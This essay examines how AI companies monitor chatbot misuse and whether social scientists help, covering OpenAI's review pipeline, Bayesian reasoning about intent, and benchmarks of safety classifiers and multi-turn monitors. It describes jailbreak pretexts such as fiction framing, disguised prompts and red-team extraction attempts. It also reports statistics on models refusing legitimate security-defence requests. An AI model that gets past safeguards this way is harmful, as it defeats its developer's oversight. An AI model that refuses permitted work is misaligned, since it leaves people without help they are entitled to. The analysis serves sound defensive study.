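# Social scientists on AI misuse-monitoring teams and what engineers miss without them

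## How AI companies look for misuse, and the argument for adding social scientists

Misuse of an AI system means a person using it to harm others or to break its provider's rules. This covers very different conduct. In February 2026 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, said it had banned accounts with links to Chinese law enforcement, romance scams and influence operations. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), some of the users had posed as a dating agency, as law firms and as US officials. Planning violence with a chatbot's help is also misuse. The term doesn't cover AI systems that misbehave without anyone asking them to, which is a separate problem with its own research.

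An AI company's monitoring team finds, reviews and acts on misuse of a model after its release. This work grew out of trust and safety, a profession older than chatbots that writes and enforces rules against abuse on online services. A common claim is that monitoring teams need psychologists, criminologists and other social scientists as well as engineers. Supporters argue that software that reads text cannot detect intent (the purpose of a request) or a developing plan (a series of steps toward a goal). How much that matters depends on which parts of the monitoring process require someone to judge intent.

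### From a refused request to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's whole process for handling violent threats, though other companies' arrangements may differ. Suppose a man who has lost his job writes to ChatGPT over several weeks. He complains about his former manager, asks what the law says about carrying a knife, and then asks what time a certain office car park empties. One night he asks how to attack someone there.

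The model itself is the first safeguard he meets. OpenAI trains it to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering factual, historical or educational questions with the operational detail left out. The model will probably refuse his last question and probably answer the earlier ones, since plenty of people ask about knife laws for ordinary reasons. After a refusal, he can reword the request or say that he is writing a thriller. Talking an AI system into doing what its developer wants it to refuse is manipulation of the model, and a successful method is often called a jailbreak. Fiction is a familiar pretext. OpenAI's account of its work against child sexual exploitation describes users who tried to get the model to produce forbidden material by asking for stories.

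An OpenAI help page describes other automated tools that check prompts, replies and uploaded files, and that typically warn the user or block the answer. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, which sort text into categories such as allowed and harmful; hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files; and blocklists of forbidden terms. The company also uses reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before they answer.

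A string-level defence judges a piece of text by its wording, without information about who wrote it, why, or what came before. Blocklists are the simplest example, and classifiers that process one message at a time are another. These defences are only part of automated monitoring. OpenAI's list also includes reasoning models, which can read a whole conversation, and the company's child-safety page distinguishes "prompt-level detection" from "context-aware classifiers".

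When a tool finds something suspicious, it flags the conversation or account for a person to review. Reports from other users can do the same. Reviewers have to weed out false positives, which are harmless users or messages that the tool has marked as harmful. Harmful cases that the tool misses are harder to correct, because reviewers may never see them. OpenAI says that in its child-safety work, human experts review material only after a classifier has flagged it. If the same holds for violence, a psychologist on the review team would never see the man's weeks of complaints unless software or another user had flagged them first. Better human judgement can improve how flagged cases are handled, but it affects what gets flagged only if it is built into the design of the tools.

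Human reviewers consider the conversation around a flagged sentence and any pattern of behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. OpenAI says it uses human review because automated systems may pick up signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance", which is close to the social scientists' own argument. In August 2025 OpenAI described the reviewers of threats to others as a small team, trained on its usage policies and authorised to ban accounts. The team's size may matter as much as its training. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. If that is right, some of what looks like poor judgement could be the result of reviewers having too little time.

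Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go on to a deeper investigation. Staff rate the overall risk against structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones, so OpenAI already accepts part of the argument for adding social scientists. Frauds and influence campaigns are investigated differently, by what OpenAI has described as a team of analysts, investigators and security engineers. This team starts with a small piece of evidence and looks for what is connected to it. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) recounts a case that began with some AI-generated social media posts, any one of which would have revealed little about the wider campaign. The investigation led to a cluster of accounts of Russian origin, all promoting a self-described "expert community" in Israel. The community's website carried copied and misattributed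 academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that cast Russia in a good light.

If reviewers find a serious enough offence, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to block new ones. The user can appeal. Milder measures include warnings and limits on access, and the company is adding more. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reported in November that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause accounts after several such chats.

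The last step is a referral, a company's report of a user to the police or another authority, which OpenAI makes when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. It made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for that figure, though it plans to begin publishing reports in early 2027. The referrals could be a careful selection from many worrying cases, could include many false alarms, or could be a small part of what reviewers should have sent. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers' judgement is good without knowing how many cases the reviewers considered and how the referred ones turned out.

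### What Irving and Askell asked for

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Askell, then researchers at OpenAI, is the best-known call for social scientists in AI safety. It addresses alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want, rather than misuse. Human values are too complicated to write down as rules, so one approach is to ask people many questions and train a model on their answers. But those answers are unreliable, because people have biases, lack knowledge, and can answer differently depending on how a question is phrased.

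Irving and Askell concentrated on one proposed remedy, debate. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a human judge reads the transcript and decides which gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that honesty is the best strategy, because an honest debater can expose a lie that the judge would have missed alone. That depends on the judge being good enough to judge better with the debaters' help. If the judge is biased or careless, the systems learn to appeal to the bias.

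In 2019 AI systems could not yet hold such a debate in ordinary language, so the two researchers proposed a social science experiment with people in all three roles and no machine learning. They had tried a toy version in which both debaters could see a picture of a cat or a dog, the judge could not, and one debater lied. Each debater could draw rectangles on the picture to support an argument, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel, the only move that could not be a lie. The honest debater usually won, but Irving and Askell distrusted the result because a judge could ask both debaters to list as many details as possible in fifteen seconds, and a human liar would stumble where an AI might not.

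They also had experts debate theoretical computer science. In one debate, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. In a later one, they let the judge interrupt with questions, and all the judges who saw the transcript identified the honest side. These trials were informal, and the researchers did not trust themselves to design better ones, which is why they wanted social scientists. They wanted to know how well untrained people judge, whether good judges can be found or trained, and whether skill in one subject carries over to another.

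Monitoring is somewhat similar, since a reviewer also reads a transcript and decides whether to believe someone. But in the debate experiments, exactly one of two people is lying, on instructions, and the experimenter knows which. The paper does not cover catching users with bad intentions. Its list of useful fields includes experimental psychology, economics, political science, neuroscience and law, but not criminology. Irving and Askell also did not assume that experts judge better. They cited evidence that expertise in a subject reduces bias, but also research on political forecasting in which "expert" forecasters may have done worse than non-experts.

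In the accompanying announcement, *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI said it planned to hire social scientists to work on these experiments full time. Several of its researchers had helped to organise a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. The best account of what followed is *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people compare careers in AI safety. Its writer was a nearly ideal candidate, with a doctorate in computational cognitive science and experience running experiments with thousands of participants. The writer found that OpenAI had been hiring at the time of the paper and that Irving later moved to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. DeepMind was by then filling a single similar job. An applicant for it reported early interviews on neural networks, coding and algorithms,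 with no questions about research on human subjects.

From this the author guessed that such jobs came up perhaps zero to two times a year, and complained that people read the 2019 paper's title far too broadly. On this reading, Irving and Askell needed a few quantitative cognitive scientists who could program, and had no such job for a master's-level economist who had never written code. The author put a question mark on the estimate and called the whole post "a bit of a hot take". The estimate also counts only jobs running human experiments alongside machine learning researchers, so it cannot show how many social scientists a monitoring team could use. People had some excuse for reading the title broadly, since the paper names so many disciplines. But the complaint is right on the main point, because a paper about designing experiments on human judges is no evidence that a team looking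 for fraud needs a criminologist.

### How the claim moved to misuse

A better source for the claim about misuse is a 2024 submission to the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that had drafted guidance for developers on managing misuse. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, and Data & Society, a research institute, argued that the draft relied too heavily on technical experts. They wrote that whether people misuse a model depends not only on its capabilities but also on who has access, what those people want, and what money and knowledge they already have. The damage depends on how well society can withstand the misuse. Because these are questions about people, they argued, developers should consult social scientists, advocacy groups and likely victims throughout, from planning and design to deployment and monitoring.

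The submission says social psychologists and behavioural economists "might be especially qualified" to advise on deception, because they study the cognitive, motivational and cultural factors that make it work. That is a sensible reason to ask them, but it doesn't measure whether their advice helps. Knowing why victims believe a scammer also may not help someone recognise the scammer in a chat log.

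Most of the practical advice concerns red teaming, which means testing a system by acting as someone who would abuse it. A red team can only test for methods its members think of, so CDT and Data & Society wanted children's mental health experts and advocates against gender violence on teams that test for sexual abuse material, and public health experts on those that test for biological weapons. They also warned against expertise that is too narrow, since specialists in complex cyberattacks might overlook phishing, where the attacker tricks someone into handing over a password. But they cite earlier research on biological attacks in which a technical skill, the ability to jailbreak the model, was a main factor in whether a red team reached its goal. They therefore asked developers to teach red teams about jailbreaks or to add people who already knew them.

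The submission rests on a more general idea, which Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace to a British coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had installed large new machines that should have raised output, but discontent and slowdowns cancelled the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute interviewed the miners and learned that the machines had broken up the small teams, paid by weight, that gave the men pride and companionship. The researchers called the mine a "socio-technical system", meaning that neither the machinery nor the social life could explain its results alone. Chen and Metcalf want AI policy to add this view to technical analysis. Their argument is a good one for studying how people use AI after its release. It applies less well to monitoring teams, because the Tavistock researchers could interview the miners, while a reviewer usually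 has only a transcript whose author may be lying.

### The argument in seven premises

None of these texts makes the whole case for putting social scientists on monitoring teams, so the argument that follows combines points from them.

1. The wording of a message often does not settle its purpose. A question about knife law can read the same from a camper and from a man with a grudge.
2. Plans show across messages that message-level tools do not join up. OpenAI grants the difficulty in a post of May 2026 on sensitive conversations, where it says that signals of risk can be subtle, "spread across messages" or buried in ordinary talk.
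3. Social science knows what such patterns look like. For this to help, its findings on violence, fraud or propaganda have to be specific enough to apply to a chat log.
4. People trained in social science judge these patterns better than other reviewers do. A person can know the research on violence thoroughly and still be wrong about the user in question.
5. Mixed teams find more in tests, such as red-team exercises, than teams of engineers do.
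6. Monitoring teams lack these people, or have too few of them, or bring them in too late to affect a decision.
7. Better judgement would lead to action: an earlier ban, say, or a referral that the company would otherwise not have made.

Someone could accept the first two premises and still reject the conclusion, because better software might close the gap they describe. A reasoning model that reads a user's whole history is not a string-level defence, and a company might gain more from building one than from hiring a criminologist, or might need the criminologist to help build it. The argument needs every premise except the fifth, since mixed teams might be better even if nobody had run a fair test. A few appointments could make premise 6 out of date. The last premise depends least on anybody's training. A reviewer may read the man with the grudge correctly, and the case may still go no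 further because a manager has set a threshold for calling the police that the evidence in a chat can't meet.

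## What the wording of a message reveals about intent

The first premise is that the wording of a message often does not settle its purpose. A safeguard might be designed to identify three things: the words in a message, what those words ask for, and why the person is asking. Someone who types "how do I kill this process?" uses an alarming word to ask for ordinary computer help. When the man with the grudge asks what time the office car park empties, his words and the request taken by itself are harmless, but his purpose is bad.

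### What each kind of filter reads

A blocklist only matches words. A trained classifier learns from many labelled examples, so it can respond to what the writer is asking for. Developers check this by giving it harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as "How can I not bomb the test at school?" The classifier described in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless prompts in one such collection. A blocklist containing the alarming words would have flagged nearly all of them. Wording still has some effect on classifiers, though. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that four of them flagged requests more often as the wording became blunter, even when the purpose stayed the same.

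Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used to check the user's prompt with one classifier and the model's reply with another. The second classifier had no access to the prompt, and some replies look innocent until you know what they are answering. Anthropic now uses what it calls an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then checks the reply alongside it, in batches, as the model writes.

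In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two designs by having people try to extract answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. The new system's rate was roughly half the older one's, but with only two weaknesses found, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Anthropic then reduced the computation the system needs by adding a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to a more computationally intensive second stage. The final version flagged 0.05% of real traffic.

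United Nations University's *From ‘Catching Bad Words’ to ‘Understanding Bad Intent’* presents this work as the shift named in its title. The first half of the title is fair, but the second half is overstated. An exchange classifier is better at identifying what someone asked for and what the model gave them. A vaccine researcher and a terrorist who had the same exchange would still get the same verdict. This may be acceptable for weapons that could kill thousands, because a company can decide to withhold certain details from everybody.

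The last type of defence is a general language model used as a judge. The operator shows it a message and asks whether the message is harmful. It can draw on far more knowledge of the world than a small classifier can, and the operator can give it as much context as will fit. But it too can only infer a purpose from the text it receives.

### One question from three people

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a text can reveal about purpose. In its odds form it reads:

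odds of harm after the evidence = odds of harm before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the user is harmful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the user is harmless. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the user is harmful, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

Suppose three kinds of people might ask a chatbot what time a certain woman leaves home in the morning and where she usually goes. A biographer wants to describe her working day. A process server, whose job is to hand people court papers, needs to find her in person. A stalker wants to follow her. Say that out of every 100 such people, 45 are biographers, 45 are process servers and 10 are stalkers, which makes the odds of harm 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. (I have made the shares large to keep the sums easy.)

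Now suppose that one in five people in each group sends exactly the same question, so it comes from two stalkers and 18 harmless people. The likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, and the odds of harm are still 1 to 9. Anyone who reads only the text must treat all 20 messages alike. Flagging them all catches both stalkers but accuses 18 innocent people, and flagging none lets both stalkers through. No program, engineer or psychologist, however well trained, can separate the two groups from the text alone.

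Most people never ask a chatbot about a stranger's morning routine, so someone who asks is more likely to be a stalker than the average user is. Among people who have some reason to ask, however, asking is no evidence of stalking. A filter can therefore detect a sensitive topic quite well and still fail to distinguish harmful from harmless interest in it.

Small differences in wording can also help. Suppose that some of these people add "without her noticing": 3 of the 10 stalkers, 9 of the 45 process servers (people often try to avoid being handed court papers) and none of the biographers. The phrase comes from 30% of the harmful users and 10% of the harmless ones, so the ratio is 3 and the odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3. Even with the correct ratio, there are still three harmless people for every stalker. A reviewer who had never heard of process servers might think that only a stalker would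 write the phrase, and would badly overestimate the ratio. Someone who knows how both groups behave could estimate it better.

Real messages often contain such clues, and people disagree about what they mean. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) collected 1,275 prompts that were difficult for an existing classifier. Annotators read each prompt by itself, wrote a sentence about what the user wanted, and judged whether the prompt was harmful. Where several people judged the same prompt, their agreement on harm was 0.55, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then trained classifiers to state the user's intent before giving a verdict, and the best of these had the highest average score on five outside tests among the systems compared. Better training can therefore help a classifier draw more out of a difficult text. However,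 the dataset records only the intent that an annotator inferred, which nobody could check against what the user really wanted.

Asking users for their reasons helps only if honest users answer differently from dishonest ones, but people who defend computer systems have to use many of the same words as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall and 30.5% of those containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload". The researchers describe the requests with and without such terms as equivalent in meaning, but they appear to have compared different requests rather than reworded versions of the same ones, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

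When students said they were defenders, with statements such as "I'm on the blue team", the models refused 21.8% of their requests, compared with 11.6% of requests without such a statement. An attacker can type the same sentence, so a model has good reason to give it little weight. Treating it as a bad sign makes sense only if attackers say it more often than defenders do. The competition data cannot show whether they do, because it contains no requests from attackers.

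### What a model cannot know

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make a broader version of the same argument in *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email, which might tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They say much the same about biological weapons, since most of the questions an attacker needs to ask are about biology in general. Propagandists can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context themselves.

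They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the purpose. They also think reviewing an account afterwards is much easier than judging each query as it arrives, because an investigator may have hundreds of queries to read and sometimes a real attack to connect them to. That supports having a monitoring team, though it doesn't establish who should be on it.

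The phishing example is slightly oversimplified. A request for an email that imitates a particular bank's security team, for instance, is much more likely to come from a fraudster than from a marketing department. The likelihood ratio is then well above 1, and refusing can make sense. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that safeguards sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor's main point still holds for the many requests that honest and dishonest people word the same way.

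Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) proved a different kind of limit in *LLM Censorship*. They distinguish filters that check a text for listed patterns, such as slurs, from filters that check its meaning, such as whether it explains how to commit a crime. Their first result uses Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property. No filter can therefore be guaranteed to recognise all harmful code. The theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and they acknowledge that it does not strictly cover real ones.

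The second result covers texts of limited length. What a text means can depend on what its recipient knows, and a filter may not have that knowledge. Under the paper's assumptions, including a model that follows instructions perfectly, the only consistent policies are then to allow everything or nothing. These worst-case proofs rule out a guarantee that a filter will work, but they don't show how often one fails with ordinary users. They also concern hidden meanings, which the stalker's question doesn't have. A filter that understood the question perfectly would still not know who was asking. Glukhov and his co-authors suggest treating misuse as a computer security problem, with access controls and user monitoring.

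OpenAI has responded to the difficulty by relying less on guesses about purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company used to train its models to comply fully with a request or refuse it, depending on whether it seemed malicious. One of those models answered one version of a question about igniting fireworks and refused another that asked for the same information. OpenAI's newer method bases training on the reply instead. Each reply gets one score from 0 to 1 for safety and another for helpfulness, and the reward is the two multiplied together, so a reply that scores 0 for safety gets no reward however helpful it is. In OpenAI's tests, models trained this way were safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe as before on openly malicious ones. The model should still consider a stated purpose, and if someone says he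 wants to blow up a building, it should refuse even a general question that it would otherwise answer.

Under this policy the biographer and the stalker might both get the same cautious answer, and how well that works depends on what the answer says. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 115 sets of prompts, each containing a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task. Answering an ambiguous request in general terms was often still unsafe, and models did better when they turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines safety with helpfulness, the average score for ambiguous prompts was 0.48 and the best was 0.63. Privacy, which covers the stalker's question, was among the weakest areas. The malicious prompts reveal their purpose, which a careful stalker would not do, so the test measures whether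 models act properly on a purpose they can read.

Judging the model's reply also does little to help a monitoring team. A model can give a possible stalker a safe answer without determining whether he is one, but a reviewer considering a ban or a call to the police has to make a judgement about him.

### General models against specialised filters

Software has got a good deal better at working out what a message asks for. The best-known evidence is BELLS, a test of misuse filters that Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) describe in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. They assembled 990 direct prompts, split equally into benign, borderline and harmful, with 11 categories of harm. They then made more than 5,000 further versions that disguised the request. They ran these through five specialised products and through general language models, which they simply asked to classify each prompt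 as harmful or benign.

The BELLS score gives a quarter of its weight to catching direct harmful prompts, a quarter to catching disguised ones, and half to leaving benign direct prompts alone. These are some of the results:

| System | Type | Direct harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | Benign prompts flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
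| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% | 0.890 |
| Mistral Large | General | 87.0% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 0.825 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |
| Prompt Guard | Specialised | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.646 |

(The paper's own summary table seems to have the headings of the two detection columns the wrong way round. Its figures for each category of harm show which is which.)

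All six general models beat all five specialised products on the overall score, and NeMo, the best of the five, is built on an older general model, GPT-3.5. Strangely, LLM Guard caught four-fifths of the disguised harmful prompts and almost none of the direct ones, apparently because it had learned to recognise the disguises. Its overall score makes it look better than it is, since a filter that never flagged anything would get 0.5. But LLM Guard and Prompt Guard specialise in detecting jailbreaks, so the test judged them partly on a job they weren't built for. The researchers reply that a filter in real use has to deal with all kinds of misuse.

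A commenter on the researchers' online post, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, raised the more serious objection that the benign prompts were too obviously benign. Language models asked to look for harm often flag harmless requests for far-fetched reasons, and a test without difficult harmless prompts would miss those false alarms. The same commenter pointed out that having a model check all of its own traffic would roughly double the computation. The researchers suggested using a smaller model as the checker, which would add perhaps 10%, but had not tried it. The harmful prompts in such tests may also be too easy, since Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that widely used safety datasets rely too heavily on alarming words.

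A larger follow-up has since overturned part of the result, finding that general models no longer had the lead on direct requests that looked decisive in early 2025. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers. On direct requests, a specialised filter called Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. The best general model caught 93.5%, not significantly fewer, but took almost four times as long.

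General models still did better than specialised filters on disguised requests, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. When a harmless request was written like a jailbreak, the typical specialised filter flagged it 50.4% of the time, compared with 14.2% for the typical general model. This difference would affect a fiction writer whose prompt is complicated but innocent. Newer general models improved mostly by flagging fewer harmless prompts, and rarely by catching more harmful ones.

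Waibl and colleagues also found a filter that seemed to rely partly on writing style to detect harmful prompts. A small model from the French company Mistral at first caught about 97% of them, far more than its rivals. Another Mistral model had written some of the prompts, and the researchers suspected that the first model was recognising the second's style. After they had the prompts paraphrased, its score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed.

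Neither study tested whether a filter can identify a user's purpose. Both leave borderline prompts out of their main scores and judge one message at a time, and neither covers the monitoring systems that large AI companies run in-house. A filter that catches 95% of clearly harmful requests might do no better than chance at telling the stalker from the biographer and the process server.

### Whether "string-level" still fits

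The term "string-level" describes a blocklist exactly. It poorly describes how a good classifier or a general model works in 2026, because these can usually tell whether a message is about an exam or an explosion. It better describes the input many of them receive, which is a single message on its own, though exchange classifiers and reasoning models can get more.

The argument that teams should hire social scientists because software only matches words is therefore out of date. Software still can't detect a purpose that the text doesn't reveal, but neither can a criminologist reading the same message. Either would do better with more evidence, such as the user's earlier messages, a second account, or a complaint from the woman whose routine he was asking about.

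## How a plan shows across many messages and accounts

The evidence a monitoring team is most likely to have about a user is his other messages. According to premise 2, plans show across those messages, and tools that examine each message separately do not connect them.

### What a plan looks like in a chat log

Some of the steps a user takes toward a goal leave traces in a chat log, though the goal itself can't be observed. The user returns to the same subject, perhaps for weeks. His questions narrow, say from workplace disputes to one manager and from offices to one building. He asks practical questions about means, place and time. He may also rehearse, by drafting what he will say or talking through how the day will go. Threat assessment, the practice of judging whether a person is moving toward violence, has a more developed theory of such signs, but these four are easy to understand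 without it.

These signs also appear in ordinary planning. Someone organising a wedding returns to it for months, narrows forty venues to one, asks about prices and train times, and practises the speech. A monitor that looked only for planning would flag many harmless plans like this one. It also needs evidence that the goal is harmful, and any single message may contain little of it.

### Adding up weak signals

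This example uses the case of the man who lost his job, without the night when he asks outright how to attack someone. It assumes that one in 10,000 people who complain to a chatbot about a former manager is planning an attack. This share is the base rate, the starting estimate before anyone considers the evidence about a particular user. The table gives illustrative percentages of people planning an attack, and of people who aren't, who would send each message. The odds in each row are the odds in the row above multiplied by the new likelihood ratio.

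| What he writes | Sent by people planning an attack | Sent by harmless people | Likelihood ratio | Odds of harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before any of these messages) | | | | 1 to 10,000 |
| Complains about the manager for a fifth week | 60% | 20% | 3 | 3 to 10,000 |
| Asks what the law says about carrying a knife | 10% | 2% | 5 | 15 to 10,000 |
| Asks what time the office car park empties | 10% | 1% | 10 | 150 to 10,000 |
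| Practises what he would say to the manager in person | 20% | 10% | 2 | 300 to 10,000 |

If a tool judged each message separately, even the most suspicious one, about the car park, would raise the odds only to 10 in 10,000. All four together raise them to 300 in 10,000, a probability of about 3%. That still leaves 33 harmless people for every dangerous one, so it would justify having a reviewer read the whole conversation but would hardly justify calling the police.

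The multiplication is correct only if, within each group, people who send one of these messages are no more likely than anyone else to send the others. Real messages often break that rule. Suppose the man asks the next day whether the car park empties earlier on Fridays. Taken alone, this question might also have a ratio of 10, and multiplying again would give 3,000 to 10,000, or 23%. But people who have asked about a car park once, for whatever reason, often ask a follow-up question. If half of them do so in both groups, the second question is no further evidence of anything, and the probability should stay at 3%. For two signals A and B, the correct rule is:

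likelihood ratio of A and B together = likelihood ratio of A × likelihood ratio of B among people who have already shown A

A less obvious kind of dependence arises when one innocent explanation accounts for the whole series, and the calculation will be wrong unless somebody thinks of that explanation. By the table's figures, 1,200 out of a million people planning an attack would send all four messages, compared with 4 out of a million harmless people, which gives the ratio of 300. Suppose that 100 of those million harmless people are writing a thriller about revenge, and that ten of these writers send all four. The harmless total rises from 4 to 14, the ratio falls to about 86, and the probability that the man is dangerous drops below 1%.

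A fair record also has to include messages that suggest an attack is less likely. The man asking for help preparing for a job interview, for example, is probably mild evidence against one. A record of only the worrying messages would make almost anyone look dangerous after enough conversation.

### Monitors that follow a conversation

The obvious engineering solution is to give the monitor the whole conversation so far. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) describes a program that can update a risk score at every message and raise an alert as soon as the score passes a threshold. This has an advantage over multiplying separate scores, because a model trained on whole conversations can learn which messages usually go together and avoid counting them twice. It will learn this only if its training examples include enough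 harmless conversations of the same kind.

Designers also have to decide what else the monitor should read. The defence in *THRD* (2026) checks whether the subject is becoming more sensitive and whether earlier messages build toward something harmful. It also assesses each reply after the chatbot sends it, and uses that assessment to help judge the next message. A reply that helps a little is rarely a violation in itself, but it may show where the conversation is heading.

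Other monitors also advise the chatbot how to reply. TrajSafe, described in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), reads all the earlier messages. It can then offer no advice, or it can suggest that the chatbot ask the user about his purpose, steer him toward a different goal or refuse. TrajSafe has to infer the user's purpose from the conversation alone.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) directly tests how much conversation history helps. The researchers ran a detector called JDPI on the same conversations twice, first on each user message alone and then with the user's earlier messages included. In both cases, one flagged message was enough to flag the conversation. With single messages, JDPI caught 93.7% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 51.2% of the harmless ones. With the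 history, it caught 95.8% and wrongly flagged 22.0%.

Those percentages fit a test of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations. If that was the size, the history helped JDPI catch three more harmful conversations and clear 24 more harmless ones. The main benefit here was fewer false alarms, although people usually argue for reading the history because it exposes hidden plans. The false alarms may arise partly because long conversations give a message-level tool many chances to make a mistake. If a tool wrongly flags 5% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 20 messages has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

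Access to earlier messages doesn't fix a badly calibrated detector. Another classifier in the same test flagged every conversation, including the harmless ones, with or without the earlier messages. JDPI's 22% would also be far too high for general use, where nearly all conversations are harmless, although the harmless conversations in the test may have been harder to judge than ordinary ones.

*Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) examines picture stories that are hateful as a whole, even though each prompt or image could look innocent. A monitor that followed the conversation had a high detection rate and a very low false-positive rate, both when users only typed prompts and when they supplied their own images. The researchers also tested tools that check a finished story. A model fine-tuned for the task (trained further on examples) caught the largest share of hateful stories but raised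 more false alarms than a model that described the story and then judged it. The researchers recommend choosing between the two according to whether a missed story or a false accusation does more damage.

These tests cover harm that happens entirely within the conversation, such as a forbidden answer or a hateful story. The man with the grudge may never ask for anything forbidden, and any harm he does will happen in the car park, so even a monitor that is excellent at noticing when someone is working toward a forbidden answer could miss him.

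### Notes carried between conversations

He may also start a new chat each time. OpenAI addressed this problem in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026). The company trained ChatGPT to use warning signs from earlier in a conversation when it interprets a later request. It also introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation.

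A separate model, trained to reason about safety, writes the summaries. OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time, and ChatGPT uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. If the man talked about hurting his manager on Monday and asked about the car park in a new chat on Thursday, a summary could give ChatGPT the context for the second question. It might then decline to give details or try to calm him down. The method covers suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but does not mention fraud or influence campaigns.

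Psychiatrists and psychologists from the company's network of physicians, including specialists in forensic psychology, suicide prevention and self-harm, advised on the design. They helped decide when the system should create a summary, how much earlier context is relevant, and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. Experts on human behaviour therefore helped shape what the software picks up before a reviewer sees any file.

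OpenAI tested the update on conversations designed to imitate high-risk situations, and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | improved by 50% | improved by 16% |
| Across several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | improved by 39% | improved by 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret because the company published no starting rates. If they are relative gains, a 52% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 91%. It is also unclear why the gain for harm to others was so much smaller within one conversation. ChatGPT may already have been good at that task, or the new training may have helped less.

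The results also measure ChatGPT's replies, not how many dangerous users a monitoring team would find. OpenAI did not report a comparison with a version built without the psychologists and psychiatrists, which would show how much their advice added. The company found no meaningful preference in everyday chats between replies with summaries and replies without them, which is reassuring about quality for other users but does not give a false-positive rate.

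OpenAI also graded the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a summary can affect every later conversation that draws on it. If a note exaggerates what the man said on Monday, ChatGPT may interpret his question on Thursday too harshly, and a reviewer who later reads both could mistake one error for two pieces of evidence.

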